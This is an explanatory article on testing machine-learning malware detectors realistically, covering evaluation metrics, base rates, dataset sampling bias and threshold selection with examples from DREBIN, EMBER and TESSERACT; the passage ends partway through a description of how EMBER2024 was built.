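# How to test machine-learning malware detectors realistically

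## What a malware detector's test score is meant to tell

Malware is software written to do harm, for example to steal passwords, encrypt a disk for ransom or send premium text messages from a victim's phone. Antivirus products have long caught it with signatures, which are telltale patterns that an analyst picks out in a known malicious file and the product searches for in other files. Signatures work poorly on programs that no analyst has looked at yet, which is one reason researchers and antivirus companies turned to machine learning. The developers of a learned detector supply labelled examples of malware and goodware (benign software), and a training procedure finds a rule that separates the two. The detector then uses this rule to label files malicious or benign.

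Research papers often report that machine-learning malware detectors are about 99% accurate. Many do much worse when the files are newer than the training data, when malware is as rare as it is on real computers, or when attackers adapt. Much of that gap has to do with how researchers run the tests.

### Hand-built features and raw bytes

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) described a detector for Android apps that is light enough to run on a phone. DREBIN collects strings from an app's manifest (the file in which every Android app declares what it needs) and its program code, without running the app. From the manifest it takes the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for, such as the one Android sends after the phone starts. From the code it takes calls to protected functions, the permissions those calls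 use, calls that often turn up in malware, and network addresses.

Each distinct string is a feature, a property that an app either has or lacks. The apps in the study yielded about 545,000 of them, so each app becomes a list of 545,000 ones and zeros, nearly all zeros. Training then gives every feature a weight. DREBIN uses a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the malicious and the benign training apps. The score of an app *x* is a plain sum:

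*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ, over the features *s* that *x* contains.

DREBIN flags an app as malware if its score *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*. In an invented example, permission to send text messages has a weight of 0.9, telephone hardware 0.2, and some feature typical of harmless apps −0.4. An app with all three features scores 0.7, so it counts as malware at a threshold of 0.5 and as harmless at a threshold of 1.

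For Windows programs, the usual hand-built description comes from *EMBER* (2018), an open dataset of features from 1.1 million files. Its second version describes each file with 2,381 numbers, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022). They cover the file's header fields, how often each byte value occurs, and statistics on the text inside the file, such as how many web addresses it contains. The dataset comes with a model made of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of tests to the numbers and adds a small positive or negative amount to the score, and training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) gives the original model's detection rate as above 92.99% with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and notes that academic work still widely uses EMBER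 as a benchmark.

A neural network can work from a file's raw bytes instead of a hand-built description. MalConv, the best-known early example, turns each byte into a few numbers, slides filters along the sequence, keeps each filter's strongest response, and combines those responses into a score. Training starts from random settings and adjusts them over many passes through the labelled files to reduce the error. Because the designer doesn't choose what to record, the network can learn patterns nobody thought of, including some unrelated to malice. *EMBER* reports that the trees, even with default settings, beat MalConv. The people who built the features ran that comparison on one dataset in 2018, so it is weak evidence about which approach is better today.

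### From a score to a verdict

Both kinds of detector end in one number per file, and someone has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware and also flags more goodware. At any given threshold a test has four possible outcomes. DREBIN's evaluation used 5,560 malicious apps and 123,453 others, and its headline result was 94% of the malware detected at a false positive rate of 1%. Applied to the whole collection, those rates would give roughly these counts:

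| | Detector flags the app | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| App is malicious | true positives (TP): 5,226 | false negatives (FN): 334 |
| App is benign | false positives (FP): 1,235 | true negatives (TN): 122,218 |

The standard measures all come from these four cells:

- **Recall**, or true positive rate, is the fraction of malicious files that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN), here 94%.
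- **False positive rate (FPR)** is the fraction of benign files that it flags: FP / (FP + TN), here 1%.
- **Precision** is the fraction of flagged files that are really malicious: TP / (TP + FP), here 81%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.87. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot make up for poor precision with high recall.
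- **Accuracy** is the fraction of all files that it gets right: (TP + TN) / all files, here 98.8%.

Accuracy tends to reach headlines, but it is the least informative of these figures. A program that flagged nothing would be 95.7% accurate on the same apps. Recall and FPR are each calculated from one class, so they do not depend on the share of malware in the test set, whereas precision and F1 change with that share even if the detector stays the same.

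All of these figures are for a single threshold. To describe a detector across thresholds, researchers plot recall against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, ROC AUC, equals the chance that a random malicious file scores above a random benign one, so perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. ROC AUC does not depend on the malware share either. Its weakness is that it includes the whole curve, even parts where the detector would flag a third of all goodware and nobody would use it.

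### Cross-validation and what it assumes

A detector can more or less memorise its training files, so a fair score has to come from other files. The common method is *k*-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles the collection, splits it into *k* equal parts, or folds, then trains a detector on all but one fold and tests it on the one left out. This is repeated until every fold has been the test set once, and the tester averages the *k* results. With 10,000 files and ten folds, the tester trains ten detectors on 9,000 files each and tests each on the remaining 1,000. Every file is used for both training and testing, and the spread between rounds shows how much the result depends on how the files happened to be split.

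The average estimates only how well the detector would do on new files from the same distribution as the collection, meaning files gathered from the same places over the same period, with the same mix of malware and goodware and the same labelling method. Shuffling ensures that the training and test files share a distribution, because both are drawn from the same collection. It doesn't ensure that files outside the experiment share that distribution, and ten nearly identical results are no evidence that they do.

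In security, the assumption that test files resemble those a detector will meet in use usually does not hold. Malware and goodware both change over time, and malware is a small minority of what people install, although it makes up half of the labelled files in EMBER's test set. The labels are also uncertain, and malware writers change their files to evade detectors.

### Ten ways to get a misleading score

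*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, by Arp, Quiring and colleagues (USENIX Security Symposium, 2022), defines ten pitfalls, covering these and other errors, and checks 30 published papers for each. A shortened version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. The right-hand column gives the share of papers in which the reviewers found the pitfall fully present.

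| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The collected data do not represent what the system would meet in practice | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong, or change later | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on artefacts unrelated to the task | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings or thresholds depend on the test set | 10% |
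| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison with other methods is missing or too limited | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The measures ignore the needs of real use, such as few false alarms | 33% |
| Base rate fallacy | The authors forget how rare attacks are when they interpret the result | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody discusses the practical limits of a laboratory test | 47% |
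| Inappropriate threat model | The authors ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |

Data snooping takes many forms. One is training on files that are newer than the test files. Another is choosing features using the whole collection before splitting it, which lets the test files shape the detector. Tuning a detector's settings by cross-validation and then reporting the scores from the same folds is also snooping. So is removing difficult files, such as apps that only a few antivirus engines flag, since a detector in use cannot skip them. Even a correct split of a well-known dataset such as EMBER can leak information, because researchers have learned about its test files from years of papers.

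The 30 papers appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2011 to 2020, according to the reviewers' own summary in *Taking the Red Pill* (2023), though some secondary accounts give the range as 2011–2021. Six of the papers, including DREBIN, are about malware detection, and the rest cover topics ranging from network intrusion to online scams. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third could settle disputes. When the evidence was unclear, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. Before any disputes were settled, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

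Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Including partial cases, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. Unsuitable measures, lab-only evaluation and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann et al., 2026), which reused the reviewers' data, puts the threat-model figure at 60%. The table gives 17%, so most of the threat-model cases were partial, meaning the paper had dealt with some of the problem but not all of it. The papers discussed only 22% of their pitfalls.

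Arp and colleagues wrote to 135 researchers whose papers they had reviewed. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the 30 papers. All of them accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their work, and they named 2.77 pitfalls on average. Those who replied may well be more self-critical than those who did not.

These percentages need some care because the reviewers picked the 30 papers as representative examples, not at random, and a single paper moves a figure by more than three points. The six malware papers are too few to support a separate rate for malware detection. The percentages also don't measure how much a pitfall inflated a result, so Arp and colleagues reran some published systems to find out.

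VulDeePecker is a neural network that searches source code for security holes. Brackets and commas, which are common in safe and unsafe code alike, were among the symbols that most influenced its decisions. A linear model with an eighteenth of the parameters had almost the same ROC AUC, 0.986 against VulDeePecker's 0.984. ROC AUC alone hid a large difference between them, because at a false-positive rate of 2.9% the linear model found 96% of the holes and VulDeePecker found 82%.

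Another test examined programs that guess who wrote a piece of code. Their benchmark came from a programming contest in which people paste in personal templates, much of which they never use. Removing the unused code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%. When the two systems tested were retrained on files without it, the loss shrank to 6% and 7%, so they could do the job, but less well than reported. Android malware detectors also took a shortcut, partly learning which app store a file came from.

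More recent reviews suggest that these habits have lasted. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2026) checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on large language models and security against a new list of nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. None of the review's topic categories is malware detection, so this is evidence about neighbouring fields. For Windows malware, *EXE-Bench* (2026) describes evaluations that use from 104 files to many thousands, split training and test files differently, and choose thresholds inconsistently. Most of them ignore change over time. Published scores for Windows detectors are therefore rarely comparable, even when the papers report the same measure.

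## Setting the malware share and the false-alarm limit

Every test result applies to a particular use of a detector, so the first step is to write down which files the detector will receive, how many arrive each day, what share of them is malicious, and how many false alarms the people reviewing them can handle. If *N* files arrive a day, a share *p* of them is malicious, and the detector has a false positive rate (FPR) of *F*, it will raise *N*(1 − *p*)*F* false alarms a day. Suppose a company receives 20,000 new files a day, 1% of them malicious, and its analysts have time for 20 false alarms a day. The detector then needs an FPR of at most 20 / (20,000 × 0.99), or about 0.1%.

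A false-positive rate (FPR) that is acceptable in one place can be unworkable in another because the number of files differs. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes two settings for a detector of malicious Python packages. The FPR is 0.1% for the maintainers of PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, and 10% for a company that checks only the packages it uses. Either setting produces one or two false alarms a day.

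Some designers set the limit as a number of false alarms from the start. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for intruders who query a company's directory of users and machines. Its threshold was chosen to catch the most attacks while averaging under one false alarm a day per customer. On the validation data, this threshold gave a false-positive rate of 8%, which would be far too high for a program that scans every file on a computer.

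A fixed limit on daily false alarms gets harder to meet as the organisation grows. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a large technology company and measured how many attacks various detection systems found within ten false alarms a day. With ten times as many machines and users, the share of attacks found within that limit halved. A set of hand-written signatures found 73% of the attacks with 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% when limited to 100.

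### From false positive rate to precision

An analyst who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real, which is precision. Take *n* files. Of these, *pn* are malicious, and a detector with recall *R* flags *pRn* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*n* files are benign, and the detector flags (1 − *p*)*Fn* of those. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms, and *n* cancels:

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

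Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained a baseline detector made of gradient-boosted trees on a newer and larger successor to EMBER. It has a recall of 94.48% at an FPR of 1%, on a test set that is half malware. Holding those two rates fixed and changing only the malware share gives the following for every 100,000 files:

| Malware share | Malware flagged | Goodware flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
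|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,240 | 500 | 99.0% | 0.97 | 96.7% |
| 10% | 9,448 | 900 | 91.3% | 0.93 | 98.5% |
| 1% | 945 | 990 | 48.8% | 0.64 | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 999 | 8.6% | 0.16 | 99.0% |

Every row shows the same detector. As the malware share falls from 50% to 0.1%, the fraction of alarms that are false rises from almost none to more than nine in ten, while accuracy increases.

The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The odds that an alarm is real are *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *R*/*F*. For this detector *R*/*F* is about 94, so a flagged file has 94 times the odds of being malware that it had before the scan. If the odds started at one in a thousand, most alarms are still false. For most alarms to be real, the FPR has to be below roughly *p* × *R*. To get 90% precision at a malware share of 0.1% with the same recall, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.01%, a hundred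 times lower. In practice, the same detector could reach that rate only with a higher threshold, which would also lower its recall.

This problem is older than learned malware detectors. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to systems that watch a computer network for break-ins. The fallacy is forgetting how rare something is. Axelsson illustrated it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick.

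For intrusion detection, Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The share of records that belong to a break-in is then 2 in 100,000. Even a system that flagged all of them would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same FPR, a recall of 70% lowers that share only to 58%, so recall makes little difference. At an FPR of 0.1%, only 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that by then the person in charge would have stopped looking at them. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were subjective, and the 1 in 100,000 figure is specific to this example, but false alarms also limit what a malware detector can do when malicious items are rare.

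### Which measures move with the malware share

F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it falls when precision falls, as the table shows. ROC AUC doesn't change with the malware share, because it measures how often a malicious file scores higher than a benign one, regardless of how many there are of each.

Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) when malware is rare. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The formula above gives the precision at each point, so a lower malware share lowers the whole curve. A detector that guesses at random has a precision of about *p* at any threshold, and so a PR AUC of about *p*, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.01 if 1% of the files are malware. A PR AUC is therefore almost meaningless unless the malware share is reported with it.

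Results from Joyce and colleagues show how much ROC AUC and PR AUC can differ. They tested their detectors on a "challenge" set of malware that no antivirus engine had flagged at first, mixed with the ordinary benign test files. The Android and PDF detectors had nearly equal ROC AUCs, 0.910 and 0.907, but their PR AUCs were 0.237 and 0.784. Malware made up about 1% of the Android test (256 malicious apps and 24,000 benign ones) and about 12% of the PDF test (805 malicious files and 6,000 benign ones). The malware share may not explain the whole gap in PR AUC, because the detectors may also perform differently at strict thresholds, and the PR AUCs alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

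Joyce and colleagues conclude that ROC AUC is misleading here because of the class imbalance. That seems right for judging whether a detector is usable, since ROC AUC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would choose. PR AUC avoids that problem but depends on *p*. Recall at a stated FPR has neither drawback, and anyone can convert it into precision for their own malware share. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) took a similar approach in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, which tested a set of Windows detectors built on language models. They measured recall at a fixed threshold and the FPR on the test files, then calculated precision and F1 for malware shares of 50%, 10% and 1%.

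### Estimating the share

The share of Android apps that are malicious is hard to determine. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected four estimates. A large, unnamed company in the industry told them in confidential emails that about 6% of apps were malicious. A measurement study called AndRadar put the share at around 8%, and Google's 2017 security report put it at 6% to 10%. In AndroZoo, a research archive of millions of apps from Google Play and other stores, it was 18.8%. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended *TESSERACT*, re-examined AndroZoo in 2023, when it was larger, and found 16.3%.

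The highest estimate is about three times the lowest. With the EMBER2024 baseline's recall and false-positive rate, a 6% malware share gives a precision of 86%, so about one alarm in seven is false. An 18.8% share gives 96%, so about one in 23 is false. That difference is tolerable, but the same threefold uncertainty around a share of 0.1% would matter far more.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. AndroZoo holds apps from many stores, including ones that host more malware than Google Play, and its malware share depends on how many antivirus engines must flag an app before it counts as malware. An archive also counts each app once, however many people installed it, so a phone maker cannot work out what share of *installations* is malicious from any count of distinct apps.

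Both versions of the study settled on 10% malware, varying between 8% and 12% from month to month. This figure was partly an average of the estimates and partly a matter of convenience. Using much less malware would have left some months with too few malicious apps to measure anything, and adding goodware would have taken too much computing. Kan and colleagues warn against treating 10% as a standard for Android, and it would be an even worse default elsewhere. In network traffic, malicious activity is a small minority, but both versions cite measurements in which most web addresses involved in software downloads are malicious. When the share is this uncertain, it makes sense to report results for several values that cover the plausible range.

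### Matching the test set to real use

Pendlebury and colleagues turned the point into a rule, the third of three. The first two are about dates and come up later, in the section on splitting files by time. Rule C3 requires the average malware share in the test set, δ, to be as close as possible to the estimated share in the wild, σ̂:

δ ≃ σ̂

To see the effect of breaking the rule, Kan and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 to 2018. They kept all the malware in the test set and randomly removed goodware until malware made up 90% of it. Recall stayed about the same and precision rose, as expected from the formula. The effect on F1 depended on the detector. With no change to the detector itself, a version of DREBIN trained on 90% malware went from an F1 of 0.39 at the realistic test share to 0.80 at the unrealistic one. DeepDrebin, a neural network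 that uses DREBIN's features, went from 0.39 to 0.84 under the same conditions.

With an inflated malware share in the test set, the F1 of DREBIN trained on 10% malware rose only from 0.47 to 0.53. That version raises few false alarms but misses most of the newer malware. Even with perfect precision, F1 cannot exceed 2*R*/(1 + *R*), where *R* is recall, so the easier test could add little. An inflated malware share therefore increases F1 most for detectors that raise many false alarms, and it can change which of two detectors looks better.

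The rule also explains the high scores reported for MaMaDroid, an Android detector that models which functions in an app call which others. Its developers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, with the top score coming from data with 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues ran MaMaDroid's own code in ordinary cross-validation and got 0.97 with 90% malware in the training and test sets, and 0.83 with 10% in both.

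An unrealistic malware share in the test set does not by itself bias recall or FPR, so Kan and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the biases they study mislead whichever measure a paper reports. A tester with a balanced test set can keep every file, measure the two rates and calculate precision for any malware share. Keeping every file also preserves the benign files needed to measure a low FPR. This method corrects only the ratio between the classes, though. If the benign files are the wrong kind, the FPR is wrong and so is everything calculated from it.

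### Changing the share in the training data

Rule C3 covers only the test set, so the designer can choose the malware share in training. A linear detector like DREBIN is trained to find a boundary between the two classes that makes few errors overall. If most of the training data is goodware, errors on goodware count the most in total, so the boundary stays far from the goodware. Adding more malware moves the boundary towards the goodware, so the detector catches more malware but also flags more harmless apps. For the highest accuracy, the training share should equal the share the detector will encounter in use, but someone who cares more about missed malware might want a higher one.

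Pendlebury and colleagues wrote an algorithm for choosing the training share, and Kan and colleagues revised it. It works like this:

1. Pick a goal (F1, precision or recall) and a maximum tolerated error. If the goal is recall, the error is the FPR. If it is precision, the error is the fraction of malware missed, and if it is F1, the fraction of all files that the detector gets wrong.
2. Hold back the latest part of the training data as a validation set, with the malware share expected in use.
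3. Train a detector on the rest at the expected share and record its average score on the goal over the validation months.
4. Try other training shares, for example in steps of five percentage points. To raise the share, remove goodware, keeping the apps closest to the boundary since they are the most informative.
5. Train a new detector at each share. Keep it if it beats the best so far on the goal and its error is within the limit.

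The 2018 version stopped at a training share of 50%, on the grounds that errors on goodware become too frequent beyond that. Kan and colleagues dropped the cap because the error limit already does that job. Here are their results for DREBIN over the first 24 test months, all with about 10% malware in the test set:

| Training share | Chosen for | False positives | Missed malware | Precision | Recall | F1 |
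|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | precision | 421 | 4,025 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| about 10% | no tuning | 596 | 3,716 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 55% | F1 | 2,970 | 2,113 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 95% | recall | 13,978 | 466 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

Tuning the malware share of the training data for F1 raised DREBIN's F1 from 0.61 to 0.64 and multiplied its false positives by five. Each additional malicious app caught came with about one and a half additional false alarms. Over the full 48 months, F1 rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, while false positives rose from 3,201 to 12,053. DeepDrebin did somewhat better. A training share of 20% raised its 24-month F1 from 0.64 to 0.68 and its false positives from 989 to 1,494. Tuning the share for precision lowered DREBIN's precision over 48 months, from 0.75 to 0.72. The validation set covered only the last four months of the training period, which may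 be too short to predict much about the next four years.

Kan and colleagues argue that retraining with a different share of malware does more than moving the threshold, because it changes the shape of the decision boundary as well as its position. That is true in principle, but the table doesn't show whether the new shape is better. Its rows have very different numbers of false positives, and lowering the untuned detector's threshold would also have caught more malware. A more informative comparison would measure both detectors' recall at the same false-alarm limit.

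### Fixing the threshold before the test

In real use, someone has to set the threshold before the new files arrive, without knowing which of them are malicious. A tester who reads the recall at 1% FPR off the test set's ROC curve has instead used the test labels to find the threshold that gives exactly 1%. The EMBER2024 baseline's 94.48% recall was measured this way, so the precision figures calculated from it are somewhat optimistic.

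The alternative is to choose the threshold on validation files that are newer than the training data and older than the test data, freeze it, and report the FPR it produces on the test set. Basciano and colleagues did this for ten detectors. For each, they took the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 1% of 2,785 benign validation files. On 6,126 benign test files, the frozen thresholds gave FPRs from 0.95% to 1.91%. If the files were independent draws from one population, most such results would fall between about 0.55% and 1.45%, so chance is unlikely to explain 1.91%. The difference is probably due in part to the validation and test files coming from different software. The benign files were split by program and not by date, so the experiment didn't include the effect of goodware changing over time.

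Reporting the real FPR also changes how the detectors compare. The system that Basciano and colleagues propose caught 93.47% of the malware at an FPR of 1.45%. The simpler detector that supplies one of its inputs caught 90.90% at an FPR of 1.11%. At 1.45%, the simpler detector would have caught 92.15%, so about half of the apparent improvement came from a looser threshold.

Using test labels to choose a detector's settings can inflate its score. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited the code of nine systems that detect intrusions from records of how processes, files and network connections interact. Four of them used the test labels to choose something. MAGIC's released code, for example, picks the threshold from the test set's precision-recall curve, although the paper describes a threshold based on false alarms. For two of the four systems, Moon and colleagues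 replaced the rule for when to stop training with one that ignores test labels. A score that combines precision with the share of attacks found, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.16 to 0.33, though the order of the systems did not change. These systems detect intrusions rather than malware files, but using test labels this way is the same mistake in both settings.

Validation data can also mislead if its malware share is wrong. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) compares two configurations of DREBIN. The original settings with a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave a precision of 0.931, a recall of 0.657 and an F1 of 0.770. Tuned settings with a threshold chosen on validation data gave a precision of 0.846, a recall of 0.842 and an F1 of 0.844. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 43% of the test files were malware, and that the FPR rose from about 4% to about 12%. With the same recall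 and FPR but a malware share of 10%, the formula gives the original configuration the higher F1, 0.66 against 0.58. A threshold that maximises F1 is only right for the malware share it was tuned on, which is a good reason to choose the threshold from a false-alarm limit instead.

### How many benign files a low rate needs

Showing that a detector has a low false positive rate (FPR) takes many benign files. Suppose a detector flags none of *n* benign test files. If its true FPR is *F*, the chance of this result is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% only if *F* is at most about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the test shows with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 3/*n*, and it cannot support a tighter limit at that confidence level. With 6,000 benign files and no false positives, the limit is 0.05%.

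A tester who wants to measure the false-alarm rate, not just bound it, needs some false alarms to count. With 100 of them, the uncertainty is about 20% of the measured rate either way.

| FPR | Benign files needed to bound it, with no false alarms | Benign files needed to measure it within about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10,000,000 |

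EMBER2024's test set has 303,000 benign files, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% well and 0.01% roughly. Only 6,000 of them are PDFs and 3,000 are Linux programs, so estimates of such low rates for those formats would be unreliable. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks require rates below 0.1%, and that distinguishing between detectors at those rates requires large test sets.

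The best recall that Basciano and colleagues report at an FPR of 0.1% is 59.15%, and the second best is 46.59%. At that rate, only six of the 6,126 benign files in their test set are false alarms. That count is compatible with a true rate from about 0.04% to 0.2%, and a few unusual benign programs with high scores could change the ranking. They read these figures from the test curve because their validation set was too small to set a threshold at that rate, since 0.1% of its 2,785 files is fewer than three.

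Too little validation data can cause many false alarms even when the rule for choosing the threshold looks cautious. Some intrusion detectors raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest one in the benign validation data. If new benign items resemble the old ones, each has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding the highest of *n* validation scores, so the size of the validation set determines the expected FPR. When Moon and colleagues shrank only the validation data for one trained detector, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

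These calculations assume that the benign files are independent and resemble those the detector will encounter. A thousand versions of one program are much weaker evidence than a thousand different programs. The bound also doesn't apply to kinds of benign files missing from the test. Canale trained MalConv on a large set of Windows files and used a threshold of 0.5. MalConv flagged 0.09% of the benign files built with compilers and tools that also appeared in the training data. When Canale left one such set of tools out of the training data, MalConv flagged 29.9% of the benign files built with it.

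## Choosing the files

The benign files that MalConv so often flagged in Canale's experiment came from build tools missing from its training data. Gaps like this usually arise from where researchers get their files. Malware tends to come from malware archives and goodware from somewhere else, such as an official app store. A detector can then score well by recognising each file's source.

### Goodware from one store, malware from another

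A researcher who draws both classes at random from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps, will get goodware mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese app stores. When Arp and colleagues examined the archive, it held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of all the apps came from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus engines flagged came from Chinese app stores.

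To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. One also had 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina, and the other had 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained a linear support vector machine on each dataset, once with DREBIN's features and once with OPSEQS's features, which describe an app by sequences of instructions in its code.

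DREBIN's recall was 96.4% with the Chinese malware and 84.6% with the Google Play malware. OPSEQS's recall fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because just one app in eleven was malicious. The published precision and recall imply that DREBIN's false positive rate roughly doubled on the same goodware, from 0.3% to 0.6%. The address play.google.com, which suggests where a developer publishes an app rather than what the app does, was among the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict.

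The shortcut may not explain all of the lost recall. Malware on Google Play has already passed Google's own checks, so it may be harder to detect regardless of the training data.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, tested the shortcut more directly. From AndroZoo they took 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from all other stores combined. Each run used 20,000 apps for training, half of them malicious, and 5,000 for testing, a tenth of them malicious. They compared five detectors, including DREBIN and HCC, a neural network that also learns from the labels of malware families (groups of malicious programs that share code or origin). These are the F1 scores, averaged over three random draws:

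| Training apps | Test apps | HCC | DREBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Google Play | Both from Google Play | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Both classes from Google Play | Both from other stores | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Both classes from other stores | Both from other stores | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Both classes from other stores | Both from Google Play | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other stores | Same pairing | 0.94 | 0.90 |
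| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other stores | Pairing swapped | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Half of each class from each group | Both from Google Play | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Half of each class from each group | Both from other stores | 0.78 | 0.66 |

A program that flagged every app in these tests would have an F1 of 0.18. HCC's F1 was only 0.08 with the pairing swapped, so it had learned mostly to tell stores apart. It passed malware from Google Play and flagged harmless apps from elsewhere. The same trained detector had the highest F1 in the experiment, 0.94, when the test repeated the pairing in its training data.

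Taking both classes from one store removes this shortcut, but the detector still does badly on other stores. An F1 of 0.26 is not far above what flagging every app would score, and F1 alone doesn't show whether the detector missed malware or raised false alarms. This matters to a phone maker whose customers install apps from anywhere, but not to a company that screens only Google Play apps. Training on both groups of stores solved most of the problem, since HCC then did about as well on each group as a detector trained on that group alone.

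Chow and colleagues recommend taking both the malware and the benign files from the same store. A researcher who uses several stores should also report the result for each one, which gives a best and a worst case.

### Two careful datasets that disagree

APIGraph and Transcendent are Android app datasets from papers at leading security conferences. Chow and colleagues ran the five detectors on both, training each detector on one year and testing it on the next, for four pairs of years. All five scored higher on APIGraph, even though both datasets cover 2014 to 2018 and follow the rules of Pendlebury and colleagues on time order and malware share. HCC's average F1 was 0.91 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. MalScan, which detects malware from the pattern of calls between an app's functions, averaged 0.72 and 0.56.

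The two datasets differ in how their apps were dated and in how many antivirus engines had to flag an app, which later sections cover. Their apps also come from different sources. Nearly all of APIGraph's goodware is on Google Play, while 82% of its malware is in VirusShare, an archive of malware, and only 10% is on Google Play. In Transcendent, 95% of the goodware and 49% of the malware are on Google Play, and most of the remaining malware comes from Anzhi and AppChina. New malware families steadily replace those in the 2014 training data in Transcendent, but APIGraph has no such trend. Because the datasets differ in all these ways, nobody can attribute the gap in F1 to any one difference.

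### How many files are enough

APIGraph and Transcendent do not explain why they used about a quarter of a million apps. One statistical approach is to take enough apps that simple proportions in the sample, such as the share of apps that request a certain permission, fall within a chosen margin of error of the true ones. Chow and colleagues used one such method, DADA, on Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. It produced a sample of 26,947 apps, only 206 of them malicious. HCC's average F1 on such samples was 0.03. The sample may have represented apps in general, but it contained far too little malware for a detector to learn from.

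They then applied the method to each class separately, which gave 19,645 malicious and 26,946 benign apps and an F1 of 0.60. Finally, they added benign apps until there were nine for each malicious one, making 196,450 apps in total, and F1 fell to 0.46. Reducing the malware share from 42% to 10% should lower precision, and therefore F1, so the lower score is not in itself evidence that the larger dataset is more representative. Chow and colleagues make a similar caveat and also warn that their method can leave out rare malware families.

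Only 0.78% of the apps in the uniform sample were malicious, even though two antivirus engines were enough to label an app as malware. The final dataset contains 10% malware because Chow and colleagues kept the share from earlier work for consistency, and they called for new measurements. Someone testing a detector for Google Play alone would have good reason to calculate precision at 1% malware as well.

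Chow and colleagues reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and identified 42 datasets. They checked each dataset against their five recommendations, which concern dates, repeated time splits, app stores, the number of engines that must flag an app, and dataset size. Forty of the 42 did not follow three or more of the recommendations. Over half mixed apps from different sources. Seventeen were large enough by statistical standards, but nobody had justified the size of any of them.

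The two exceptions were Transcendent and the dataset of Pendlebury and colleagues, and even Transcendent has the store imbalance described above. The standard is demanding, and earlier researchers could hardly have followed its recommendation to use a measure that Chow and colleagues had just proposed. The 95% therefore shows that these habits are common, but not how much they inflated results.

### How Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024

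The files in EMBER2024 come from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through about 70 antivirus engines. Joyce and colleagues collected them over 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024, in these steps:

1. Each day, list the files that someone uploaded to VirusTotal for the first time, and fetch the scan results within 24 hours.
2. Fetch the results again at least 90 days later, when the engines have had time to catch up.
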